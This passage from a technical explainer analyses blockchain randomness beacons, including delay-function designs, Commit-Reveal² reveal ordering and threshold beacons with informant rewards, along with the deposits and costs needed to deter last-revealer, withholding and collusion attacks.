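A single independent participant who publishes the output prevents both attacks. To stop that, Carol would have to keep the output out of every block until the cycle ends. Even if the participant finished computing it only an hour before the end, she would have to keep it out of 600 blocks, most of them baked by other people. The defence fails if nobody else computes the output. A tip of two cents hardly pays for hours of computing, so Tezos depends on bakers who run the function because they want the chain to be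 secure.

A planned change would reduce the reward for manipulating the seed. Tezos' *Protocol Ushuaia*, the change log of the June 2026 upgrade, describes a selection method that distributes blocks by weighted rotation instead of independent draws. Each baker would get close to their proportional share whatever the seed. The code is in place but isn't active on the main network.

### Recovering the missing number

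The commitments become unnecessary once nobody can foresee the result. In Unicorn, a design published by Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski in 2015, participants publish their random numbers before a deadline. Somebody then combines the numbers and runs a delay function on them. Carol may see Alice's and Bob's numbers before choosing her own, but she can't find out in time which choice would help her.

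Unicorn has no reveal step, so participants have nothing to withhold and need no deposit. But somebody has to run the slow function in every round, even when everyone behaves honestly.

Bicorn, Choi and colleagues' design, needs the slow function only when someone withholds their secret number. It uses timed commitments, which anyone can force open with a long computation. The Bitcoin lotteries' timed commitments only impose a fine after a deadline. Each participant picks a secret number *α* and publishes *c* = *g*^*α*, where *g* is a public value. A one-time setup produces *h* = *g*^(2^*t*) by repeated squaring.

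The participant's contribution to the result is *h*^*α*. Anyone who knows *α* can compute this almost instantly. If the participant withholds *α*, others can square *c* repeatedly and reach the same value, because

(*g*^*α*)^(2^*t*) = (*g*^(2^*t*))^*α*.

If several participants fail to reveal their values, the group can multiply all the commitments together and run one long computation on the product instead of opening each commitment separately. The result is the same as if everyone had revealed, so withholding no longer changes it.

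This basic version has a flaw. Carol can run the slow computation in advance on a value *ω* until she finds a result she likes. If she commits last, she can publish *ω* divided by the product of everyone else's commitments. The other contributions then cancel out, and the result is the one she prepared. Choi and colleagues offer three remedies:

- Carol must prove that she knows the *α* behind her commitment.
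- She must publish a hash of her commitment before seeing anyone else's.
- The protocol raises each commitment to a power that depends on all the commitments, so the planned cancellation fails.

The third remedy is the cheapest in practice. It costs each participant about 570,000 units of gas on Ethereum, compared with 110,000 for ordinary commit-reveal. Choi and colleagues put the larger amount at just under $6, assuming an ether price of $1,000. Recovery costs another 2.3 million units plus 170,000 per participant, or about $40 for a group of ten.

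Carol can still impose that cost on the others by staying silent, so Choi and colleagues suggest fining participants who misbehave. Like the deposit in Abidha and colleagues' beacon, the fine only has to cover costs, which here are the $40 and the computing time.

Recovering a withheld number wouldn't prevent Carol from learning the result early. Suppose recovery takes an hour. Alice and Bob reveal their numbers, and Carol combines them with her own to compute the result at once. If she stays silent, everyone else has to wait an hour. She can't change the result, but she can spend the hour betting on it, and a $40 fine won't deter her if the bets are large.

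Choi and colleagues think this weakness is unavoidable in any protocol with a fast route for honest rounds and a slow one for recovery. They advise assuming that attackers know the result as soon as commitments close. A lottery that uses Bicorn must therefore stop taking bets by then.

Mondal, Rooparaghunath and Gupta (2023), in *Poster*, describe the same weakness and propose a protocol called RandGener. Each participant sets up their own delay function with a secret shortcut. In each round, they commit to a random input, then use the shortcut to compute the function's output, which they publish. If someone doesn't publish, the others recover the missing output by computing it the slow way. The protocol then rewards the participants who published and penalises those who didn't.

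Participants also watermark their proofs by making the prime ℓ depend on their identity as well as on *x* and *y*, so nobody can copy a proof and claim the reward under another name. Mondal and colleagues don't specify the size of the rewards or penalties. A penalty that covers the recovery work would be easy to calculate, but one that deters participants from learning the output early would again have to match the value of outside bets.

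### Can an attacker buy a head start?

Delay functions assume that attackers can't compute much faster than everyone else. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, argue that this assumption isn't enough, because an attacker will rent faster hardware if the prize justifies the expense. They conclude that many proposed delays of a few seconds are economically insecure.

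In their model, an honest computer takes *T* seconds. The attacker's hardware is *δ* times as fast and costs *c* dollars per second. She finishes in *T*/*δ* seconds at a cost of *cT*/*δ*. If finishing first earns her *V* on average, the attack doesn't pay when

*T* ≥ *δV*/*c*.

If an attacker's hardware is three times as fast and costs $0.05 per second to run, offsetting an expected gain of $10 requires a delay of 3 × 10/0.05 = 600 seconds. She then computes for 200 seconds and spends the $10 she stands to gain. A five-second delay would cost her about eight cents. Offsetting a gain of $100 would require a delay of 100 minutes.

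For a beacon like Ethereum's, Shang and Chen assume cheaper hardware and a gain of $50 per block, which gives a delay of 3.1 days. At $10,000 per block, the delay would be 629 days. They accept that such delays are impractical and recommend additional defences.

Some of their extensions don't follow from the model. They say that a coalition of ten attackers requires a delay ten times as long because each member pays only a tenth of the cost, but each member also gets only a tenth of the prize, so the threshold stays the same. They also warn that an attacker who can try many inputs requires much longer delays. In their example, however, the formula gives 141 seconds for 1,024 inputs, compared with 600 for one. An attacker would do best to try two, which raises the required delay to 636 seconds.

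The result depends most on the assumption that an attacker who finishes first always collects the prize. In the basic model, the input is already fixed when she starts computing, so finishing first lets her learn the output early but not change it. *V* should therefore be what she can earn from early knowledge, which may be far less than the value at stake.

The formula requires no delay for a lottery with a $10 million jackpot if ticket sales stop before the inputs close. By the time an attacker learns the winning number, she can no longer buy a ticket or change an input, so early knowledge earns her nothing within the lottery and *V* is zero. If a single attacker could win the whole jackpot by finishing first, the formula would require a delay of 19 years.

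The lottery still needs a delay to stop her from choosing her input with the result in view. If inputs stay open for *W* seconds after she has seen everyone else's, her computation must take longer than that, so

*T* > *δW*.

With a 12-second window and hardware three times as fast, the delay must exceed 36 seconds. Shang and Chen are right that a five-second delay would fail, but the reason is that it is too short for the window, not that it costs too little to compute. A larger prize matters here only if it pays for faster hardware, which increases *δ*.

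Their concern is justified where people can still act on the result after the inputs close. Shang and Chen point out that even if honest participants always publish the output, the attacker learns it *T*(1 − 1/*δ*) seconds before they do and can trade in that time. This head start grows with the delay. Hardware three times as fast gives her 3.3 seconds to trade when the delay is five seconds, and 400 seconds when it is the recommended 600. A longer delay therefore raises her computing costs but also gives her more time to recover them by trading.

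On Tezos, a head start probably gives little advantage in baking, because everyone learns the seed about two days before it takes effect. The safeguard for side bets is to stop accepting them before anyone could know the result. A longer delay can't replace this safeguard, since in Bicorn, for example, a participant who withholds learns the result without running the slow computation.

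## Commit-Reveal²: a random reveal order backed by slashing

A delay function hides the result until it is too late for anyone to withhold a contribution, but somebody has to run the long computation. Commit-Reveal² uses only ordinary hashing. The last participant to reveal still sees the result first, but the protocol picks that participant at random. Lee and Gee published the design in 2025 for Tokamak Network, a project that develops software for Ethereum-based chains. Participants, called operators, must pay a deposit before they can contribute.

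### Two layers of commitment

Each operator picks a random secret *s* and hashes it twice. The first hash, *c*ₒ = H(*s*), is the inner commitment, and the second, *c*ᵥ = H(*c*ₒ), is the outer commitment. A round then has four steps.

1. **Commit.** Every operator publishes the outer commitment.
2. **First reveal.** Every operator publishes the inner commitment, and the contract checks it against the outer one. The secret stays hidden, because the inner commitment is itself a hash.
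3. **Order.** The contract hashes all the inner commitments together to get a number Ωᵥ. Each operator's score is *d* = H(|Ωᵥ − *c*ᵥ|). The operator with the highest score reveals first and the one with the lowest reveals last.
4. **Second reveal.** The operators publish their secrets in that order, and the hash of all the secrets is the result.

With hashes shrunk to the range 0 to 99, suppose Ωᵥ is 52, Alice's outer commitment is 17 and Carol's is 60. The commitments differ from Ωᵥ by 35 and 8. If 35 hashes to 81 and 8 hashes to 14, Alice has to reveal before Carol.

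Carol can't arrange in advance to be last, because she must fix her outer commitment before she sees anyone's inner one. Ωᵥ depends on every operator's inner commitment, so a single honest operator makes it unpredictable. If Carol could see the other inner commitments first, she could try different secrets until one put her last, which would take about five tries in a group of five.

Without the final hash in the score, the operator whose commitment was closest to Ωᵥ would reveal last. Carol could then try secrets until her commitment fell near the middle of the range. Against one opponent, this would make her last 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

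Copying a commitment, as in the attack on RANDAO, wouldn't cancel anyone's contribution here, because the result is a hash rather than an XOR. But two identical outer commitments would have identical scores, and the contract accepts a reveal order only if each score is strictly lower than the one before. The contract therefore has to reject duplicate commitments, or a copier could block the round.

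### How often colluders come last

Suppose five operators toss a coin, and Carol wants heads. In ordinary commit-reveal, she can always wait until the others have revealed. In Commit-Reveal², the order is random, so she is last in one round out of five. If Dave colludes with her, one of them is last in 40% of rounds, and they hold the last two places in 10% (2/5 × 1/4).

How much the pair can do with the last two places depends on how the protocol treats a missing secret. The contract code needs every operator's secret to produce the result, and operators' signatures include a timestamp that distinguishes repeated attempts at the same round. Commit-Reveal² therefore follows the restart rule, so holding the last two places gives no more advantage than holding the last one. Under a skip rule, the pair could choose among four results.

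The order comes from an ordinary commit-reveal, which has its own last revealer. Carol can wait until the others have published their inner commitments and then compute the order. If neither she nor Dave would be last, one of them can withhold an inner commitment and force a new attempt with a new order.

The table shows the colluders' chance of heads if deposits don't deter them and the group expels anyone who withholds.

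| Colluders among 5 operators | Chance that one is last | Heads, ordinary commit-reveal | Heads, random order | Heads, random order and withholding in both reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 40% | 87.5% | 61.3% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 93.8% | 69.4% | 78.1% |
| 4 | 80% | 96.9% | 80.6% | 90.6% |

The random order removes most of a lone attacker's advantage but much less of a majority's. If anyone can join, Carol can gain a majority by paying deposits for more accounts. With 16 accounts against four honest operators, she would reveal last 80% of the time.

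### The same deposit for a rarer attack

Random order makes the attack rarer, but it doesn't reduce the deposit needed to deter it, because Carol decides whether to withhold only after she knows that she is last and what the result will be. She never risks her deposit in the rounds where she reveals early.

In the 1,000-ETH bet from the RANDAO example, the net penalty must therefore still be at least 1,000 ETH. If it is only 500 ETH, she gains 500 ETH on average each time she withholds. Under ordinary commit-reveal, she can withhold whenever she would lose, so her average profit is 250 ETH per bet, counting one attempt per bet. With five operators in random order, her average profit falls by four fifths, to 50 ETH per bet.

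Protecting the order takes a much smaller deposit than protecting the result. A new order gives Carol a one-in-five chance of being last, and even then she would need to withhold only half the time to save 1,000 ETH. The new order is therefore worth at most 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100 ETH to her, and she won't forfeit more than that to get it. Withholding in the first reveal is a problem mainly where the deposit is already far too small to protect the result.

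Deposits must grow in proportion to the prize. If a coin toss decides who gets $10 million, a new draw is worth $5 million to the loser, so ten operators would have to lock up $50 million between them. In the version of the protocol that Lee and Gee recommend, operators pay the deposit once, when they register, so it has to cover the most valuable draw that anyone might base on their numbers. RANDAO's clients, by contrast, can set a new pledge for each round.

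Random order also does little against bribes from outsiders. Somebody is last in every round, and the order tells a briber whom to approach.

### The leader sees every secret

Running everything on the blockchain is expensive, so Lee and Gee also built a hybrid version in which a leader collects most of the messages privately.

1. Operators send the leader their signed outer commitments. The leader condenses the list into a Merkle root, a single hash that fixes every entry, and posts only that on the blockchain.
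2. Operators send their inner commitments, from which the order follows.
3. Operators send their secrets in that order.
4. The leader posts all the secrets and signatures in one transaction. The contract hashes each secret twice, rebuilds the Merkle root from the results, checks the signatures and computes the random number.

After step 3, the leader knows the result before the public does. The leader is therefore in effect the last revealer in every round, whatever the order among the operators. A leader who has bet on the result could refuse to post it if it is unfavourable, so the leader's deposit must satisfy the same condition as an operator's.

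Other operators could remove this power by posting the secrets themselves. According to the protocol summary in Tokamak Network's published code package, *@tokamak-network/commit-reveal2-contracts*, operators broadcast their secrets, so everyone would have them. The operators would also need each other's signatures, and the contract would have to accept the transaction from someone other than the leader.

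A dishonest leader can also help a colluding operator reveal last, out of turn. In the hybrid version that Lee and Gee describe, the contract receives all the secrets at once, so it can't check the order in which they reached the leader. Suppose Carol should reveal before Alice, but the leader tells Alice to go first. Alice can protect herself by withholding her secret until she has seen Carol's and checked it against Carol's inner commitment. If secrets go only to the leader, she has to trust the leader that it is her turn.

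The first step needs similar care, because the leader can still change the list if operators send their inner commitments before the Merkle root is final on the blockchain. A leader who also runs an operator, or colludes with one, could then try different secrets until that operator comes last in the reveal order. Honest operators need to check that the root is final and contains their own commitment before they send anything else.

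### Who went silent?

Private messages make blame harder to assign. If the leader reports that Bob never sent his secret, the contract has no record showing whether Bob was silent or the leader ignored him. A dispute process can settle this by moving the missing message onto the blockchain. The leader publicly demands the secret, and Bob meets his obligation by posting it there before a deadline. If he misses the deadline, the contract has a public record of the failure and can slash his deposit.

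Tokamak Network's code implements slashing and has separate contracts for disputes and for recovering from failures. It covers failures by the leader as well as by operators. The protocol's design implies that how much a party could gain by staying silent varies greatly from one failure to another.

| What is missing | Who is silent | What they may already know | What the round needs to continue |
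|---|---|---|---|
| Outer commitment | an operator | nothing useful | the commitment, or a list without that operator |
| Merkle root | the leader | nothing useful | the root, or a new attempt |
| Inner commitment | an operator | the reveal order | the commitment, or a new attempt |
| Secret, before the last place | an operator | not the result, unless all later operators collude | the secret, or a new attempt |
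| Secret, last place | an operator | the result | the secret, or a new attempt |
| Final transaction | the leader | the result | someone else to post it, or a new attempt |

Deterring the last two failures requires a far larger deposit than deterring the others. But an operator's crashed computer looks the same at every place in the reveal order, so smaller fines for early places would be fairer to honest operators without weakening the deterrent much. The exception is when colluders hold several places at the end, since the first of them could withhold and pay only the smaller fine.

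Lee and Gee don't specify how large the deposit should be or who should receive it if it is forfeited. If the other operators share it equally, the two-account trick from RANDAO works here too. With five operators, Dave would receive a quarter of Carol's deposit, so the deposit would have to be 1,333 ETH to impose a net penalty of 1,000 ETH. If a colluding leader also received an equal share, the deposit would have to be 1,667 ETH.

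### Waiting for a turn

In ordinary commit-reveal, everyone reveals within the same window, so an operator whose connection drops for a minute can send its number later. In Commit-Reveal², operators reveal their numbers one at a time, in an order nobody knows until the first round of reveals is over, and one slow operator delays everyone after it.

On Ethereum itself, if each operator waits to see the previous secret in a block, ten operators need at least ten blocks, or two minutes. With a one-minute limit per turn, the second reveal could take ten minutes. Honest operators would lose their deposits more often if the limit were shorter. A longer limit would give the last operator, who has already seen the result, more time to place bets or negotiate a bribe.

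The hybrid version is more forgiving in one respect, because an operator who loses contact with the leader can still answer a public demand on the blockchain. Answering costs a transaction fee, so a hostile leader can harass operators by pretending not to receive their messages. A hostile operator can also harass the leader by ignoring every private request and answering each public one just before the deadline. Neither misses a deadline, so slashing for missed deadlines would not stop them. The rules for who pays dispute fees therefore matter as much here as the deposit.

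### What a round costs

Lee and Gee measured the gas used in one round of each version. The table adds an estimate for ordinary commit-reveal, based on the Bicorn comparison's figure of about 110,000 gas per participant. The dollar amounts use Lee and Gee's average prices for the second half of 2024, which were 12.66 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas and $3,202 per ether.

| Version | Gas, 2 operators | Gas, 10 operators | Cost, 10 operators |
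|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commit-reveal (estimate) | 220,000 | 1,100,000 | $45 |
| Commit-Reveal², all on the blockchain | 569,412 | 2,484,566 | $101 |
| Commit-Reveal², hybrid | 100,732 | 175,569 | $7 |

On the blockchain, adding a random order to ordinary commit-reveal more than doubles its cost, because each operator sends three messages instead of two and the contract has to check and store the order. With ten operators, the hybrid version costs about 93% less than the full version, and each extra operator adds only about 9,000 gas. This saving comes from collecting messages privately. Ordinary commit-reveal could do the same, as the dealer-based beacon by Abidha and colleagues shows.

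The hybrid figures are for a round in which everyone cooperates. When a dispute moves messages onto the blockchain, the cost rises towards that of the full version, where each extra operator adds about 239,000 gas, or $10 at the same prices.

### From prototype to use

Lee and Gee present the protocol as a way to reduce the risk of last-revealer attacks, not eliminate them. Their 2025 paper leaves to future work both formal security proofs and a thorough economic analysis of the incentives. The code package describes the protocol as "provably secure", but proving that nobody can predict the reveal order wouldn't show that a given deposit deters the operator who reveals last.

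The system still seems to be in development. Tokamak Network's *Bi-Weekly Engineering Update* (2026) for early February reports 3,225 changed lines of code in Commit-Reveal² and 1,739 in a related project, DRB-node. The package's deployment instructions cover a local chain and two public test networks, where ether has no monetary value, so the threat of losing a deposit there wouldn't deter anyone.

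By early April, the developers were also working on another source of randomness. Tokamak Network's *Bi-Weekly Engineering Update* (2026) for that period reports 74,381 changed lines in a project that builds a verifiable random function into a blockchain. Such a function lets the holder of a secret key compute a random-looking number that anyone can check, so a round doesn't need a group of operators to reveal in turn.

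## Collective confiscation and rewards for informants in an escrowed lottery beacon

Whoever holds the key to a verifiable random function can compute every result before the public sees it, and this early knowledge leaves no evidence that could justify taking a deposit. *Economically Viable Randomness* (Yakira, Grayevsky and colleagues, 2020) proposes a beacon that splits the secret among many participants and pays a large reward to anyone who proves that they learned it too early. The reward comes from all the participants' deposits, including those of people who did nothing wrong.

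### Splitting a secret

A threshold scheme splits a secret among *n* parties so that any *t* + 1 of them can reconstruct it and *t* or fewer learn nothing. Adi Shamir's method from 1979 hides the secret in a polynomial. For *t* = 1 this is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and a dealer picks the line *f*(*z*) = 7 + 3*z*. Alice receives *f*(1) = 10, Bob *f*(2) = 13 and Carol *f*(3) = 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off *f*(0) = 7, but a single point fits a line through every possible secret. For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *t*, which takes *t* + 1 points to determine. (Real schemes use remainders modulo a large prime instead of ordinary numbers.)

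Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) points out that Shamir's scheme assumes a trusted dealer, since a dishonest one could hand out inconsistent shares. Paul Feldman's extension lets recipients check their shares. The dealer publishes *g*^7 and *g*^3, where *g* belongs to a group in which nobody can feasibly compute the exponent from a power of *g*. Bob checks his share, 13, by confirming that *g*^13 = *g*^7 × (*g*^3)^2.

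The dealer still knows the secret. Torben Pedersen's 1991 protocol removes the dealer by having every participant share out a secret of their own. Each participant adds up the shares they receive, and the results are shares of *x*, the sum of all the secrets, which nobody knows. Multiplying the published values gives *X* = *g*^*x*, which commits the group to *x* without revealing it. Such protocols are called distributed key generation (DKG).

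A lottery can use *x* as its random number. The group publishes *X* before ticket sales open and reconstructs *x* after they close. One silent participant can't stop the draw, because any *t* + 1 of the others can reconstruct *x*. But any *t* + 1 participants could also pool their shares while tickets are still on sale, learn *x*, and buy a winning ticket.

### The first reward for betrayal

Classical threshold schemes assume that an attacker controls at most *t* participants. In *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019) object that an attacker who already controls *t* has a strong incentive to buy one more. They assume instead that all participants want to maximise their profit. Their key-generation protocol, Escrow-DKG, uses a smart contract to hold deposits and settle disputes.

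1. Each participant pays a deposit and submits a hash of the public value for their own secret. The hash prevents latecomers from choosing a secret to fit everyone else's.
2. All participants publish the values needed for Feldman's check.
3. Each participant sends every other one an encrypted share.
4. The recipients check their shares. Anyone who receives a bad one can complain to the contract and submit proof.

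If a complaint is justified, the attempt ends, the culprit loses their deposit, and the group can start again. The contract destroys half the deposit and pays the other half to the complainant or the rest of the group. A participant who uses the two-account trick that weakened RANDAO therefore recovers at most half the deposit.

The contract keeps the deposits after key generation. If a participant then submits *x* too early, the contract pays them *t* deposits and destroys the rest of the money. The 2019 paper calls this "framing" and illustrates it with a lottery that raises 1,000,000 coins from ticket sales. The lottery has 250 participants, who each deposit 10,000 coins, and *t* is 225.

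Suppose Carol holds 100 shares and Dave holds 126, together just enough to learn the winning number. If both keep quiet and steal everything, Carol's portion is about 442,000 coins. If she frames instead, she forfeits her own 100 deposits but receives 225, a profit of 1,250,000 coins. If Dave frames first, she loses 1,000,000. Whatever Dave does, Carol does better by framing, and the same holds for Dave, so neither has reason to start the conspiracy. By the paper's calculation, two conspirators could trust each other only if each had invested at least 1,130,000 coins.

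Blocking the result is much cheaper in this example because it takes only 25 participants, who would lose 250,000 coins in total. If a failed lottery refunds its players, someone who had spent 300,000 coins on losing tickets would profit by covering that loss. *Economically Viable Randomness* prevents this by limiting how much the lottery may pay out.

### A lottery with 300 deposits

In the 2020 design, each deposit is one coin and entitles its owner to one share. Suppose participants make 300 deposits. The beacon then goes through four phases.

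1. **Registration.** Anyone can join, and one person can make several deposits.
2. **Commit.** The participants run Escrow-DKG, and the contract publishes *X*. If the run fails, honest participants get their deposits back. The lottery sells no tickets until this phase has succeeded.
3. **Pending.** The lottery sells tickets while *x* stays secret. Anyone who submits *x* during this phase receives 300 coins, and the beacon shuts down.
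4. **Reveal.** After sales close, the participants exchange shares privately, and one of them submits *x*. The contract checks that *g*^*x* = *X* and returns the deposits. If *x* doesn't arrive by the deadline, it confiscates all 300.

The deposits thus guard against two offences, which require different numbers of shares.

| Offence | Shares needed | Most the culprits can gain | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
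| Blocking the result | 100 | just under 100 coins | they lose at least 100 coins |
| Learning it early | 201 | just under 100 coins | whoever reconstructs *x* can collect 300 coins by betraying the rest |

Revealing last gives Carol little advantage here. She may well learn *x* from other people's shares before she sends her own, but the others can recover *x* without her unless 100 shares are missing.

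### Why 200, 100 and 300

The threshold is *t* = 2*n*/3, or 200. If the owners of 100 shares refuse to take part in the reveal, only 200 shares remain, one fewer than needed. The refusers lose at least 100 coins, so blocking is unprofitable if it earns them less than that. Yakira and colleagues therefore set the maximum illicit profit at *P* = *n* − *t* = 100 coins. Illicit profit is what people gain beyond what they would have made with a perfect source of randomness. The contract publishes *P* together with *X*, and a lottery can comply by keeping its total payout below *P*.

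The informant's reward is 300 coins because that is all the money the contract holds. A larger reward makes betrayal more tempting, so there is no reason within the model to hold any back.

A higher threshold makes it harder to learn the result early but easier to block it. The threshold also determines how rich a participant can safely be, because a rich conspirator could offer to compensate the others if somebody informs.

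Suppose Carol has deposited 40 coins and owns another 60. She needs 161 shares from other people, who would lose 161 coins if anyone informed. She can promise them her 60 coins, and a failed lottery might hand them just under 100 more through its refund rules. That is still less than 161, so at least one of them would end up worse off. In general, if *a* is a participant's deposit and *e* is the money she has outside the contract, the compensation falls short as long as

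*a* + *e* ≤ 2*t* − *n*.

| Threshold *t* (of 300) | Payout cap *n* − *t* | Most that one participant may own, 2*t* − *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 140 | 20 |
| 180 | 120 | 60 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 220 | 80 | 140 |
| 240 | 60 | 180 |

At two thirds, both limits equal *n*/3.

The threshold version requires much smaller deposits than ordinary commit-reveal, in which 300 participants might have to deposit 100 coins each, 30,000 in total, to protect a 100-coin prize. The Bitcoin lotteries that compensate every player need even larger deposits. In the threshold version, 300 coins in total are enough because nobody can block the result without losing 100 deposits.

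### Why innocent participants pay too

Any 201 shares produce the same *x*, so when an informant submits *x*, the contract can tell that people have pooled their shares, but not which people. Asking the informant for the conspirators' shares as proof wouldn't help because, as *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* explains, someone who knows the polynomial can compute everybody's share and could use innocent people's shares to accuse them.

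If participants sent their shares to the contract, it could identify whose were missing when a result was blocked and fine only those people. Yakira and colleagues rejected this because processing hundreds of shares on Ethereum would cost too much. They chose collective punishment instead, which allows someone willing to lose 100 coins to destroy 200 belonging to others.

Blocking also costs less when some share owners are offline by accident. If the owners of 60 shares are offline, an attacker with 40 shares can stop the draw, losing 40 coins for a gain of up to 100. The analysis doesn't cover this case because it assumes that everyone can take part.

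Collective fines can penalise operators for an accident, as happened in Keep, a beacon that ran on Ethereum from September to November 2020. A group of 64 operators produced each number, and the contract fined every member if the group missed its deadline of about an hour and a half. On 11 November, an unannounced Ethereum fork disrupted the beacon. According to *rfc 19 random beacon v2*, a proposal to redesign the beacon, three groups in a row lost money before any operator in the US had noticed the problem.

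The fines were small because the network was new. *KEEP network (Random beacon/ECDSA groups) risk*, a guide for operators, puts them at 1% of the minimum stake, or 800 tokens per member. That comes to 51,200 tokens per group, of which the contract paid 5% to whoever reported the failure and destroyed the rest. Under the full penalty planned for later, each member would have lost their whole minimum stake for the same failure.

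The redesign, described in Keep Network's *Keep Random Beacon v2*, punishes silence less severely. The fine for failing to produce a number rises gradually to 1,000 tokens per member over about a day. If someone proves that a group has misused its key, each member loses 100,000 tokens, the entire minimum stake. Separate penalties make sense because a power cut can stop a group from responding, but it can't make 33 people sign something they shouldn't.

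### Conspiracies that fall apart

Yakira and colleagues prove that following the rules is a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. An ordinary Nash equilibrium ensures only that no single participant gains by deviating, which is a weak guarantee under collective punishment. If the owners of all 300 shares refuse to reveal them, no participant with fewer than 201 shares can recover the result alone. Universal refusal is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, even though everyone would prefer to get their deposits back.

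A strong Nash equilibrium, as Chatterjee and colleagues define it, also requires that no group can change its strategy in a way that benefits every member. Honest behaviour is not a strong Nash equilibrium here, because the owners of 201 shares could steal the prize and each gain about half a coin per share.

Coalition-proofness, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, lies between the two. It considers only stable conspiracies, in which no member or subgroup would profit from betraying the others. A plan to steal the prize doesn't count against the equilibrium if it gives one conspirator a reason to inform.

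The proof has to allow for side contracts, which conspirators can use to bind each other. For example, Carol could lock up coins in a contract that returns them only if nobody informs. If she could also promise to hand over the informant's reward, the others would have nothing to fear from her. She can't make that promise credible, because an informant chooses which account the beacon pays and can name a new one. A side contract controls only the coins that pass through it, so it can't reach the reward in that account.

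Suppose a group breaks the rules. If any member loses money beyond their deposit, that member would have done better to stay honest. Otherwise, there are four possibilities.

- **The secret stays safe and the result appears on time.** The lottery yields no illicit profit. The members can only move their own money around, so they can't all gain.
- **The group blocks the result.** Every deposit is gone, so a member comes out ahead only by gaining more than they deposited. The total illicit profit is below 100 coins, so the members who come out ahead own fewer than 100 shares. Blocking takes at least 100, so at least one member is no better off.
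- **Somebody informs.** The informant can't compensate all the others, as in Carol's case, where 160 coins had to cover losses of 161.
- **The secret leaks and everyone keeps quiet.** Someone in the group has reconstructed *x*. If it is Carol, with her 40 deposited coins and 60 others, informing leaves her with at least 240 coins even if she forfeits everything she pledged. Keeping quiet leaves her with at most 140, her deposit plus the whole prize. If the group promises her more than that, the extra must come out of another member's pocket, and that member would do better to leave.

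The third and fourth cases depend on the limit on wealth. If Carol could pledge several hundred coins, she could ensure that she would lose coins by informing. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) shows that, in a related setting, rewards for reporting fail in this way when colluders post enough collateral.

The model also assumes that conspirators never trust each other. Suppose Carol, Dave and Erin are friends with 67 shares each, 201 in total. One of them informs and splits the 300 coins with the other two, so each receives 100 coins for a deposit of 67. They don't need to manipulate the lottery, because their profit comes from the 99 honest deposits. The 2019 rule would have prevented this, since it pays an informant only *t* deposits, or 200 coins here, and destroys the rest. Paying out every deposit gives strangers more reason to betray each other, but it also lets friends profit by informing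 on themselves.

### The Ethereum version

The prototype runs on Ethereum and is designed for 100 to 256 deposits. The upper limit comes from key generation, in which each participant has to interact with all the others. To save money, participants generate the keys privately and involve the contract only in disputes.

Disputes would be expensive if the contract had to check a share by itself, because with *t* = 200 Feldman's check multiplies 201 terms. In the 2019 paper, the two sides instead find the step where their calculations diverge. The accused posts an intermediate result from the middle of the calculation, and the accuser agrees or disagrees. Each round halves the range in dispute, so after about eight rounds the contract needs to check only one step.

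In a reveal, participants combine their shares in less than a second, and the contract verifies the result for 113,000 gas, however many people took part. That is about $5 at the late-2024 prices in Lee and Gee's comparison, before the other costs of the transaction. One participant pays the fee, and the contract refunds it from everyone's deposits. To prevent overcharging, the contract accepts competing submissions for five blocks and refunds only the cheapest.

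Informants need more protection, because if Alice submits *x* openly, anyone watching the network can copy it and pay a higher fee to get in first. She therefore submits a hash of *x* together with her account address, waits 30 blocks, and then reveals both. This takes about six minutes, so the lottery can leave a longer gap than that between the last ticket sale and the draw. Otherwise, conspirators could pool their shares at the last moment and buy a ticket when it is too late for anyone to complete the two steps.

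Keep's redesign needs no such delay because each informant submits the group's signature on the informant's own account address, which is useless to anyone who copies it. But conspirators who jointly sign only the next random number never produce this kind of evidence.

Places are limited and go to the highest bidders over a 24-hour registration period. To make last-minute takeovers harder, the contract accepts one bid per block, and each must beat the lowest current bid by 3%. If one-coin deposits hold all 256 places, an attacker could still win 171 of them for about 176 coins in 34 minutes, unless the others notice and raise their bids. She could then reconstruct *x* alone and either steal the prize or inform on herself to take everyone else's deposits.

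### How rich is too rich?

The contract cannot enforce the rule that no participant may own more than a third of the total deposits, because it can only check accounts, and one person can have many. It also cannot check what people own elsewhere, which counts towards the limit too.

With 256 deposits of 1 ETH, no participant may own more than about 85 ETH in total, which excludes many people who might want to run a lottery beacon. Larger deposits raise the limit, but accommodating someone with 10,000 ETH would require deposits of about 117 ETH each, and the contract would lock up 30,000 ETH.

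The proof assumes that participants can only transfer their own coins to each other or destroy them, so it doesn't cover a wealthy gambler who never registers but offers to reimburse the conspirators for their losses.

### Payout caps and side bets

The cap is the design's most useful idea for anyone choosing a deposit. The beacon publishes how much its deposits can protect, and players can check that the lottery stays below that amount before buying a ticket. RANDAO's clients had to guess what a result might be worth to an attacker.

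This limits the prize to a third of the money locked up. At 5% a year, locking 300 coins for a week costs about 0.3 coins, or 0.3% of the largest permitted prize. Participants will want more than that to cover the risk of losing their deposits through somebody else's fault. The 2019 example pays them a quarter of all ticket revenue, which is a 10% return on their deposits.

But the cap applies only to the lottery that requested the number. Yakira and colleagues exclude outside bets from their model and acknowledge that such bets would make the randomness worth more than the cap allows.

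Outside profits can defeat the defence against blocking more easily than the reward for informants. Suppose the lottery limits its payout to 90 coins, and the owners of 100 shares would save another 50 coins on outside bets if no number appeared. They could then gain up to 140 coins by forfeiting 100. With the reward for informants, a participant who owns 100 coins in all would need to make more than 200 coins from early knowledge before staying silent became more profitable than informing.

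### Finding a winning ticket without the secret

Rewarding informants works only if somebody learns *x*. Conspirators could avoid learning it by using secure multi-party computation, which lets a group compute a result from private inputs without revealing them to each other. They could compute a winning ticket from their shares without anyone seeing *x*, so nobody could claim the reward.

Yakira and colleagues reply that such computations are too slow. They cite a test in which seven parties took about 20 seconds to compute a single SHA-256 hash, around ten million times as long as an ordinary computer. The lottery has to make use of this slowness by letting players choose their own ticket strings and hashing each ticket together with *x* to decide whether it wins, so that conspirators have to try one ticket after another. If it picked the winner by dividing *x* by the number of tickets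 and taking the remainder, conspirators would need only one joint computation.

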